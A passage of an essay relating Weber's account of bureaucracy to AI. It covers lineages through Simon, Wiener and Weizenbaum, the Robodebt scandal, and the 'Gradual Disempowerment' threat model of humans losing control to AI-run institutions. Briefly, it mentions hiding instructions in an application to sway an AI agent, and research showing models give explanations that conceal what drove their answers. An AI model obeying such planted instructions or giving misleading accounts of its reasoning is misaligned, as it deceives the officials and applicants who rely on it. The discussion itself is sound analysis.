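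So Simon, an inventor of AI, had certainly read Weber, but the order of events does not suggest that Weber led him to AI. *Organizations* came out after the Logic Theorist, and Simon's chief debt in the study of administration was to Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). The Logic Theorist drew on formal logic and on ideas about how people solve problems. At least one concept passed from computing to the study of administration, since Simon says in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) that he borrowed the word "program" from computing to describe the routines of an office.

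A story in Simon's autobiography shows how closely he connected the two subjects. In January 1956, before the Logic Theorist was running on a computer, he gathered his wife, his children and some graduate students and gave each a card with one component of the program. Each person did only what the card said, and together they carried out the procedure. The exercise resembled Weber's description of an office as a machine made of people, but Simon needed no help from Weber to think of it, since he only wanted to test a program that was not yet ready to run.

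### Dubarle's governing machine

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's 1948 book on the subject in *Le Monde* on December 28 of that year. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would collect information about production and markets, allow for how people usually behave, and predict how situations would probably develop. A state that owned one would be better informed than any of its citizens. Dubarle wrote that the Leviathan of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes was only a pleasant joke compared with this.

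Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the machine was far too crude to seize power. He was more afraid that a few people would use such machines to control the rest, or that leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He then extended the warning to organizations, which he thought could also be machines. When an organization uses people as cogs and levers and rods, he wrote, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood." His examples include bureaus, armies, large laboratories and corporations.

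This is very close to Weber's Vienna speech and his "living machine." Wiener had studied in Göttingen and read German, so he could have known both, but the passage gives no sign that he did. Dubarle names Hobbes, whom Wiener had also mentioned in *Cybernetics*, and Wiener illustrates his point with "The Monkey's Paw," a horror story about a wish that comes true in a terrible way. By 1950 the image of the worker as a cog was common, and cinema audiences knew it from Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* (1936). Wiener could also draw on his own experience. He had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, and in 1947 he publicly refused to send one of his wartime papers to an engineer working on missiles. Until somebody finds a letter or a marked copy, the sensible conclusion is that he thought of the idea independently.

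### Where Weizenbaum got his argument

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that computers ought not to make some decisions even if they can. It also describes large computer systems that nobody understands as a whole any longer, so nobody answers for what they do.

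Early in his book, Weizenbaum lists writers who had already expressed alarm about the unchecked advance of science and technology, among them Lewis Mumford, Hannah Arendt and Jacques Ellul. Weber is not on the list. But one of Weizenbaum's main targets is what he calls instrumental reason, which can find the means to any end but cannot judge which ends are worth having. He quotes Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) on this point.

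In a note to his first chapter, Horkheimer compares his distinction between two conceptions of reason with the one that "the Max Weber school" drew between functional and substantial rationality. He adds that Weber did not believe any kind of reason could choose between ends. Each step from Weber to Weizenbaum is therefore documented, although the link is Horkheimer, a critic of Weber. Weizenbaum also read Arendt, who knew Weber's work through Jaspers, but it is harder to say which of her ideas came from Weber.

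In this way, Weizenbaum inherited Weber's contrast between calculating means and judging ends, but not Weber's argument that bureaucracy was permanent. He thought that people could still refuse to build certain systems, and he wrote the book partly to persuade them to refuse.

### AI beside states, firms and markets

Several recent writers have compared AI with older institutions, but not all of them start from Weber. In *The Handover* (2023), the politics scholar David Runciman argues that people began handing decisions to artificial agents long before computers, when they created modern states and corporations. He bases this argument on Hobbes, who introduced the state as an "artificial man" and likened it to a machine that moves itself, as a watch does. Runciman knows Weber well, and his *Confronting Leviathan* (2021) has a chapter on him, but he finds Hobbes more useful for thinking about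 AI.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) made a similar comparison in the *Economist* essay "Artificial intelligence is a familiar-looking monster." They describe markets and bureaucracies as vast, impersonal systems that turn what millions of people know into simplifications others can use. A price simplifies people's reasons for wanting copper, and a census category simplifies a family's circumstances. They cite the economist Friedrich Hayek on prices and the anthropologist James Scott on how states classify their subjects. The essay has no reference list, so its sources can be identified only from the names it mentions. In an earlier blog post, Shalizi called such systems "the coldest of all cold monsters," Nietzsche's phrase for the state.

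Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans (2025) developed the idea in "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies," published in *Science*. They compare these models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which let people draw on what others have learned. The idea of an office as an information processor is close to Simon's, and Shalizi teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon spent most of his career. A path from Weber through Simon is therefore conceivable, though a shared employer is hardly evidence for it.

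In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies (2024) draws on cybernetics, mainly the work of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Wiener's ideas to companies. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a decision follows from a rule, so that nobody the victim can reach can change it. In one of his cases, staff of the Dutch airline KLM put 440 ground squirrels through a shredder at Schiphol airport in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. Weber's account of officials applies to this very well, as does Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody," though Davies develops his argument mainly from Beer.

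These four works share a subject with Weber, but none bases its argument on him. They draw instead on Hobbes, Hayek, Scott and Beer.

### Seventy references without Weber

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the fear that people will lose their influence over institutions step by step, without any AI seizing power. The January 2025 version does not mention Weber in its text or in its reference list of about seventy entries. The list also omits Marcuse, Habermas, Simon, Wiener and Weizenbaum. One part of the survey of earlier work is headed "Economics, History, and Sociology," but it includes no classical sociologist.

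The authors do cite social scientists on particular points:

- Anthony Giddens, for the idea that people act on large social systems which in turn shape their future.
- Charles Tilly, for the claim that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens.
- Margaret Levi, for the point that governments can collect taxes only if most people comply willingly.
- Michael Lipsky, and Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno, on the discretion that officials use when they apply the law.

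They cite Allan Dafoe and Morgan MacInnes and colleagues on the pressure of competition, quoting them as saying that "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory." Weber describes similar pressure on the old cloth merchants in *The Protestant Ethic*. Dominic Leggett, another of their sources, describes corporations as machines that enforce a single purpose.

Weber could have reached the paper indirectly. Giddens wrote a book on Marx, Durkheim and Weber, and an introduction to a reissue of Parsons's *Protestant Ethic*. Levi has an entry with Audrey Sacks on the beliefs that lead people to accept a government, a question that political scientists usually trace back to Weber. But Kulveit and his co-authors use Giddens for one general remark, and the works on discretion stress how much judgment officials exercise, whereas Weber's ideal type stresses rules. Kulveit and his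 co-authors also acknowledge help from Claude and ChatGPT with writing and editing. Developers train such models on huge collections of text that almost certainly include Weber, so one of his ideas might have entered the paper that way unnoticed. No reference list would show it, and nothing in the paper requires that explanation.

More often the citations are to people who already worked on AI or the far future. Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in 2019. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate under competitive pressure until they trade mainly with one another, and Scott Alexander imagined corporations that no longer need people. These writers are much more likely sources than Weber.

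### How much Weber influenced

If Weber had never written, Marcuse's lecture would not exist, and Habermas would have had to begin his essay somewhere else. Weizenbaum would probably have had a less developed idea of instrumental reason to work with, and March and Simon's work would be a few pages shorter. The Logic Theorist, Dubarle's governing machine, Wiener's warning and the argument of 2025 would most likely be much the same.

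On this evidence, Weber strongly influenced the philosophical criticism of technology and, indirectly, one important critic of computing. His influence on the people who now fear AI-run institutions is unproven, and his influence on the 2025 paper looks slight at most. His general influence on social science does little to explain where this fear came from, because it reaches everyone who writes about states and firms, including writers who don't fear AI. An interview or a draft in which one of the authors credited Weber would be a good reason to revise this judgment.

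## What changes when AI systems replace officials

Weber called the office a living machine because people were its moving parts. If a town or ministry replaces those people with software, how much of his account still applies depends partly on the kind of software. In many government software systems, programmers write every rule by hand. In a learned model, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's answers match a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An AI agent is a learned model, now usually a language model, that can also operate other software and carry out a series of steps by itself. Hand-written programs and learned models differ in the qualities Weber valued in an official, though writers on automated government often discuss them under one name.

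### The clerk and his replacement

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a student essay by Gwan Yu Tjiook on the Dutch site 4TU.Ethics, describes why AI is attractive from Weber's standpoint. Software would follow the rules more strictly and take an unpredictable, biased human out of the process. Tjiook then sides with Dan McQuillan, who wrote *Resisting AI* (2022) and fears AI because it fits bureaucracy so well. McQuillan borrows Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness and argues that a system with no critical attitude would make bureaucratic injustice worse while appearing neutral. Weber's own list of the features of bureaucracy suggests that AI fits it less well than either view assumes.

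Suppose the town where the baker applied for her permit replaces the clerk with an AI agent. The town can imitate the clerk's fixed duties fairly easily by giving the agent access only to the permit records, although developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will stay within the limits they set. Offices divided the work because no one could learn all of it, but that reason has largely gone, since a single general-purpose model can read both building plans and tax returns. The town would keep separate offices only if it wanted them to check each other.

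The agent can also keep better files than the clerk did, recording every document it opened and every step it took. But Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that digital systems don't automatically keep such records or prevent people from altering them later. The town has to require such records when it buys the system.

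General rules are harder to preserve. A hand-written program applies the same rule to every application, and the baker's lawyer can read that rule. A learned model also treats identical applications alike, at least if the operator fixes its settings, but nobody can give the lawyer a rule to read. The town could tell a language model to apply the local regulations, and it might do this well, but the lawyer would have to guess how it interprets a vague phrase such as "adequate ventilation." She also had to guess how the clerk would interpret it, but she could telephone him and ask.

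Weber also wrote in *Economy and Society* that "rationally debatable" reasons stand behind every act of bureaucratic administration, either a rule that covers the case or a weighing of ends against means. An AI agent can produce a page of reasons in seconds, probably better written than a clerk's, but the page may not describe what led to the decision.

An AI model has read far more than a clerk, so in that sense it is better trained, and it could probably pass the clerk's examination. But the examination admitted many people with different consciences. Schmitz and Bryson, following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that this variety gives a civil service some of its stability, because officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and some of them question instructions or blow the whistle. Unlike a group of clerks, copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

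AI agents differ from Weber's officials in discipline, salary and career. Weber's official is reliable partly because he wants to keep his post, rise in rank and collect his pension, whereas an AI agent has no career or pension to protect. Developers can train a system to respond to rewards, but Schmitz and Bryson object that whoever controls it can switch off that response or replace its memory, so no penalty has a lasting effect on it. One benefit is that a rival cannot bribe the agent to refuse a baker's application, though he might hide instructions to it in the text of his own, a trick that has worked on many language models.

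The company that sells the agent does have a livelihood to protect. Weber's officials do not own the equipment they work with, but some earlier rulers relied on vassals who brought their own horses and weapons and could take them home. A town that rents its agent from an AI company is somewhat more like those rulers than the modern state Weber described. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider could go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and that a system a government depends on could be used for blackmail.

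If the agent refuses the baker unlawfully, the town can retrain it or delete it. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible. A person has to answer for the refusal, and the town should decide who before the case arises. The town also shouldn't expect the agent to resist a new master as senior officials in Berlin resisted Kapp in 1920. The agent may refuse some orders, but whoever gains control of it can have it retrained. Weber's claim that the apparatus will work for anybody who controls it may be truer of software than it was of the German civil service.

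### From the street to the screen to the system

Software began taking over officials' decisions long before learned models were good enough to make them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes three stages of this shift, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as cases.

- In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with the applicant or the motorist and judges the case with some freedom. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can let him off with a warning.
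- In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but they type the facts into a program that works out most of the answer.
- In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the ordinary case from beginning to end. A camera photographs the car, a computer finds the owner from the license plate, and a fine arrives in the mail. The remaining staff build the system, manage it, or answer questions from the public.

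Bovens and Zouridis thought that in the last stage, discretion moves to the people who design the system. A programmer who decides what counts as "living away from home" settles thousands of students' grants at once without meeting any of them. Parliament never voted on that decision, and a court may see it only if a student sues.

The European Union designed its travel authorization system, ETIAS, to compare travelers' personal data with risk indicators. According to 4TU.Ethics, the software automatically authorizes people it labels "not risky" and sends the other applications to an official, who decides. Only a person can refuse an application, which is a sensible safeguard. But the official opens a file that the software has already labeled risky, and people tend to trust such labels even against their own judgment.

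The sociologist A. Aneesh called rule through code "algocracy" in *Virtual Migration* (2006), a study of programmers in India who worked for American companies. In an ordinary office, a clerk who knows the rule against approving a bakery without a fire inspection can break it and take the consequences. If the software will not issue a permit until someone enters an inspection date, the clerk doesn't need to know the rule and cannot simply ignore it.

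Algocracy, or rule by algorithm, doesn't fit Weber's definition of domination well, because a clerk who can't move past an electronic form until he enters a date isn't obeying anyone's command. But someone decided to require the date, and the clerk can still enter a false one, so code constrains people less completely than the word "algocracy" suggests.

### The case for continuity with Weber

Some scholars think that digital government is Weber's bureaucracy in a new form. In *Digital Weberianism*, Muellerleile and Robertson (2018) disagree with enthusiasts who believed that the internet was breaking down the iron cage. They identify three features of Weber's office: expert staff, codified procedures with a right of appeal, and control of the files. In their account, data scientists now replace the trained officials, code and platforms direct the work, and digital footprints replace the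 paper archive. They think the new bureaucracy is less visible than the old one and more entangled with private companies, and that people accept it partly because numbers seem disinterested. The parallel is persuasive for experts and files but weaker for the right of appeal, because software provides one only if somebody builds it in.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that many complaints about AI repeat older complaints about rationalization. They distinguish systems that fail to work as advertised, for example because they misjudge members of a minority, from systems that cause trouble because they work "too well." Better engineering can often help with the first kind.

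They illustrate the second kind with a thought experiment. A country agrees that it wants less economic inequality. Policymakers choose a measure to minimize, such as the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. They also decide which parts of the tax code the system may change and which data it may use. The system then uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and repeats those that score well. It might raise the tax on one group, observe how people respond, keep the change if inequality falls, and go on adjusting.

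Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend such a system. Even if it worked perfectly, they say, it would push aside other values such as freedom and turn citizens into experimental subjects. It would also learn to shape people's preferences, which in a democracy are supposed to set the goal. Making the system transparent would not remove these objections, because transparency belongs to the same drive to make everything calculable. But they see one real advantage in the system, because policymakers would have to state their goals openly.

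Software that calculates a tax return by fixed rules clearly fits Weber's account of bureaucracy. Software that keeps changing the rules fits less well, because the rules Weber described stay the same long enough for people to learn them. If the tax rate on a bakery's profits changed whenever the system learned something, the state might be able to predict its results better, but the baker might find it harder to plan.

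### Bureaucracy as a chain of people

Schmitz and Bryson also regard AI as a continuation of rationalization, but they emphasize responsibility more than calculation. On their account, each official in a bureaucracy answers to another, up to elected politicians and through them to the voters. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for secure jobs and little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. This arrangement works because people mind losing rank, money or liberty.

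Some scholars use the term "ethics sink" for a situation in which people treat an AI system as the responsible party, and no human bears the responsibility that someone should. They attribute ethics sinks to decisions about how to design the system and the office around it, and don't think they are inevitable when governments use AI. They would require a clear line of human accountability for every decision and staff who can verify that the system works. They would also keep AI out wherever it weakens an office's ability to carry out the law faithfully or provide long-term stability.

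The person accountable for an AI agent's decisions must also have the power to change the outcome. Otherwise she becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an employee who has two minutes to approve each of the agent's refusals is there mainly to take the blame.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, is a good test of these accounts because investigators later examined a huge number of documents to find out who had decided what. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare benefits from people who had supposedly underreported their income. It obtained each person's yearly earnings from the tax office and divided them evenly across the fortnights of the year, or of the period the employer had stated. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported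 for a fortnight, and they could not explain the difference, the department demanded repayment.

A simplified example with invented figures shows what could go wrong. A student has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She truthfully reports an income of zero and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns 1,000 dollars in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports 13,000 dollars for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get 500 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 100. Someone earning 500 should receive 300, so she appears to have received 200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The system calculates a debt of 2,600 dollars and adds a 10 percent penalty, for a total of 2,860. She owes nothing, because the Social Security Act based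 her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it.

Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the change in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under the new measure, the department planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years with as little human involvement as possible, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly total without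 any warning that the system would use their answer to raise a debt.

The department claimed an estimated 1.73 billion Australian dollars in invalid debts from about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a royal commission. The government recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement the following year. Holmes found at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, according to *'Crude and cruel'* in The Daily Aus.

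### Whom the Royal Commission held responsible

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, a briefing told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. He authorized further work on the plan. The proposal that went to the cabinet in March said no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

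The commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes that passage. Shorten was a political opponent of Morrison, who has rejected the findings against him. Holmes accused a later minister, Alan Tudge, of a "reprehensible" media strategy against the scheme's critics. She accused Christian Porter and Stuart Robert of misleading the media, and Michael Keenan of failing to satisfy himself that the scheme was legal. But she concluded that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, could not reasonably have known about the legal concerns.

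The commission blamed officials too. It found that the chief lawyer at Human Services did not warn her superiors about the legal risk because she knew that "such advice was unwanted by them," as InQueensland (2023) reported. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet submission, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The investigators did not have enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and the chief lawyer.

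People directed Robodebt. They chose the method, hid the legal advice and defended the results. But no single person was in charge of all this, and the cabinet approved the scheme without being told about its method. That is close to Weber's picture of the ruler as an amateur among experts, except that Weber's experts frustrate their masters, while these officials, Holmes wrote, went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings."

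To many recipients, Robodebt must still have looked like rule by nobody. The staff who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. That supports Schmitz and Bryson's view that ethics sinks come from design decisions. But their requirements would not have been enough, because ministers and senior officials were already in a clear line of accountability, and anybody with the student's payslips could have checked her debt. That accountability took effect only after an election had changed the government and an inquiry had questioned the people involved. Robodebt also doesn't fit neatly into Mökander and Schroeder's two kinds of trouble. The debts were wrong, but the main fault was the method the designers had chosen, so better engineering alone would not have helped.

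Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt give individuals more protection but do little about the structural sources of such harm. The commission's evidence gives him some support, because the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and two other supervisory bodies all failed to stop the scheme.

### Kadi justice and the oracle

The commission made 57 recommendations, including that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its view that such a system needs "human agency at its centre." Publishing the method would have been effective against Robodebt, which contained no learned model, because a page of arithmetic is enough to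 show that the student owes nothing.

Publishing a learned model would help much less, because even an expert with all its billions of numbers might be unable to say why it refused one applicant. This is the main difficulty with treating AI as a perfected form of Weber's bureaucracy, since he valued officials and judges above all for being calculable.

An opaque model puts everybody through the same calculation and uses only the data it receives, so a student's illness does not affect the result if the form has no field for it. Under what Weber called kadi justice, or judgment case by case without general rules, the kadi considers the particular person in front of him, and a good plea may move him. An opaque model may still look like a return to kadi justice, because in neither case can anyone state the rule in advance.

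Two of Weber's other categories fit AI decisions better. One is "empirical" justice, which he set beside kadi justice and in which judges reason by analogy from earlier cases. A learned model also works from past cases, but it does not reliably identify the ones that mattered, so a lawyer may not be able to argue that her client's case is different, as she could with a precedent. The other category comes from his sociology of law, where he called a procedure formally irrational if it relies on "means which cannot be controlled by the intellect," such as an oracle. People who consulted an oracle followed an exact procedure and received an answer that nobody could check. An office does something similar when it fills in every field correctly, submits the file to an opaque model and acts on the score.

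Unlike the oracle, a model can be tested in advance. If it agrees with experienced inspectors on 970 out of 1,000 old permit applications, the town can predict its overall performance better than that of a newly hired clerk. The baker still cannot work out her own answer before she applies, and her oven may be one of the cases where the model and the inspectors would disagree. Weber had little reason to separate these two kinds of calculability, because a known rule lets everyone predict both the overall pattern and their own result. With a learned model, the people who run it can have the first kind while the people it judges lack the second.

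Schmitz and Bryson think that the difficulty is manageable. They argue that nobody fully understands how an official's brain reaches a decision either, and that staff can check what a system produces without knowing how it works. If software highlights where two documents disagree, a clerk can read both and see whether it is right. Such checking works well for tasks of that kind but poorly when software rates a family as a high fraud risk, because the clerk has nothing to compare the score with.

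Language models can give reasons in ordinary words, but the reasons may be misleading. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models of that time then tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but even a correct explanation is text the model produced, and no one can simply assume it records how the model reached its answer.

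Officials also invent reasons after the fact, but a parliamentary committee can question two of them separately and compare their stories. Investigators can test a model in a way they cannot test a clerk, by resubmitting the baker's application with a different surname, or with the oven a meter further from the wall, and seeing whether the answer changes. Whether the baker has a right to such a test depends on the law.

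### How far AI runs institutions in 2026

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that eleven federal agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These inventories do not show how many decisions software makes without an official, and a program that summarizes meetings counts as much as one that assesses claims for benefits.

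*Rule by Algorithm* (Irimia and Foster, 2025) presents the US Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led at first, as a move from "rule by desk" to rule by AI. But the evidence it quotes is Musk's statement that "a basic search" of the social security database had found 20 million dead people marked as alive, and such a search does not need AI.

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* explains that software may decide a case alone, recommend a decision, or only guide an official through the facts and the law. The Australian government has consulted the public about a legal framework for all three uses and received more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complains in *Safeguards Are Urgently Needed to Prevent a Robodebt Repeat* (2026) that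 nothing has changed since the Robodebt royal commission. She says the government is introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support that leave staff little room to overrule them.

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system an official's title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant that already helped people use the government's website, as a minister that would keep corruption out of public contracts. However, the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a human being is legally accountable for Diella and the title is mostly presentation. The title could still do harm if bidders or voters came to believe that the software was responsible. Software that takes no bribes also does not prevent corruption among the people who write the criteria for a contract.

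Anthropic, the private company that develops the Claude models, has reported a more substantial change, saying that Claude writes much of the company's code. An AI developer is not a typical employer, since its staff build the system and are unusually well placed to check its work. Writing code also falls short of running a firm, as long as people still decide what the code is for.

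## Gradual disempowerment compared with Weber's argument

Software that does most of an institution's work remains a tool as long as people decide what the work is for. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose this role too, even if no AI system schemed and each did what its operator asked. A machine-learning conference accepted a version of their argument as a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

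### The six claims

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems now produce results that broadly satisfy what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they cannot work without human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
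4. Where the systems already reward harmful conduct, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, and applies the word to institutions as well as software. Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it depends on them. The paper argues that this tendency is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

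Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly for their own benefit, because customers have money to spend, and most customers get that money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labor. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and the same self-interest would lead suppliers to make other things for other customers. Weber had already observed that firms respond to wants backed by money. Kulveit and colleagues add that most people have the money only because their work is useful.

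### Taxes, soldiers and laws

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states treat citizens fairly well for similar reasons. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing the people they govern, so they benefit from keeping those people educated and productive. If most taxable income came from AI, a government would lose that reason and depend on the profits of AI systems instead. The paper compares this to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other rents and can buy the loyalty of its elites and army without asking much of the public.

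This is a tendency with exceptions. Norway has had a large oil income since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily, so it is only a partial test of the claim.

Governments also depend on soldiers and police. This limits how much harm a government can do to the groups they come from, and individual soldiers may refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits, and might let a government break up protests before they grew. People also still write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems drafted most statutes and decided most cases, a lawyer might need an AI system to tell her what a statute meant.

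Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI. Countries that rely on human staff might fall behind their rivals, and software can be cheaper than officials. Software that its operators can control also does not take bribes, build up a power base or object on grounds of conscience, and the lack of objections would appeal to some rulers.

### Losing influence while growing richer

Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 coins a year and its people receive 80 of them. AI then takes over most of the work, output rises to 5,000, and people receive 400 through shares, benefits or a basic income. Their income is five times as high, but their share of output has fallen from 80 percent to 8, and most of the economy now produces what somebody or something else pays for. This is relative disempowerment, and it might come with less crime, better public services and other signs of prosperity.

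Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer get the basics. Suppose people once earned 80 coins and spent 40 of them on food, housing and heating. Data centers and automated factories also need land and energy, and their operators can outbid households for both, so the same basics might later cost 500. People would then go short even if their income had risen to 400 and entertainment cost almost nothing.

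In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last ones. Workers who judged by their pay would therefore have good reason to feel reassured until quite late. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that there might be a long period in which people enjoyed their luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. He expects the frightening phase only when land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce. A family living on an acre of land might then look criminally decadent to everyone who could use the acre for something else.

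Neither kind of disempowerment is necessarily permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Germans lost nearly all influence over their government after 1933 and recovered it after 1945, but only because foreign armies had defeated that government. If people in every country had lost influence in the same way, no outside power would remain to help them recover it.

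### Whether usefulness gives people influence

Weber would have objected most strongly to the second claim, because he thought people could be indispensable and still have no power. His example was slaves, who were treated as property even when an economy depended on them completely.

Duvenaud made a more modest version of the claim when he told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Slavery is consistent with this, since an owner who relies on his slaves' labor has to keep most of them alive. But it suggests that usefulness protects survival much better than it protects influence.

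Weber nevertheless thought that usefulness had sometimes brought influence, for example in war. In lectures published after his death as *General Economic History*, he traced democracy to the rise of disciplined infantry in the cities of ancient Greece and medieval Europe. A city that needed ordinary men to fight had to arm them, and the weapons brought them political power. This is very close to implicit alignment. Unlike the slaves, the soldiers could act together to withhold what the city needed.

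Weber's own country was slow to follow the pattern. Prussia asked millions of men to fight in the First World War while still weighting votes by how much tax each voter paid. The men got equal votes only in November 1918, after a revolution.

The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes the related criticism that the whole framework depends on an estimate of how well today's institutions serve people, and that everything built on it would need re-examining if the estimate were wrong. Kulveit and colleagues say only that institutions are fairly well aligned now, and they list slavery-like abuses among the things markets still support. Weber would probably have rated that alignment lower. This weakens the first claim more than the third, because people who have only a little influence, based on others needing their work, can still lose it when that need ends.

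### Competition, comfort and the way back

Weber and Kulveit and colleagues agree most closely about competition. Weber held that the market removes manufacturers who defy its norms for long, and Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Weber's cloth merchants had to give up their free afternoons to stay in business. In the newer argument, firms often have to give up supervision. If one freight broker has an employee approve every contract, which takes an hour, and a competitor lets software sign within seconds, the competitor gets the cheapest trucks first. The careful broker will soon be under pressure to drop the approvals. If she does, she will still own the firm but will know much less about what it has agreed to.

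Neither argument requires a conspiracy. AI companies resist regulation to protect their profits, governments finance AI research to keep up with other governments, and no one has to want the overall result. Weber described the market this way when he wrote of masterless slavery, but he thought an office always had somebody at the top. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to the state, whose leaders would keep their titles while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, wrote those laws and interpreted existing ones.

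In both accounts, comfort makes it easier to accept losing a say in government. An efficient AI-run state with little crime would suit the people Weber warned about in 1917, who want nothing from government except good administration. But Weber was trying to talk his readers out of a preference, whereas in the 2025 argument people might care a great deal about having a say and still not notice they were losing it, because growth would hide the change.

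They give different reasons for thinking the order hard to reverse. Weber thought that people could not dismantle a bureaucracy because everyone depended on its experts. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the usual means of correction, such as votes, strikes and protests, would lose their force. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo gives an explanation closer to Weber's, in which institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People who no longer make decisions lose the ability to make them, and then cannot contest what the systems decide.

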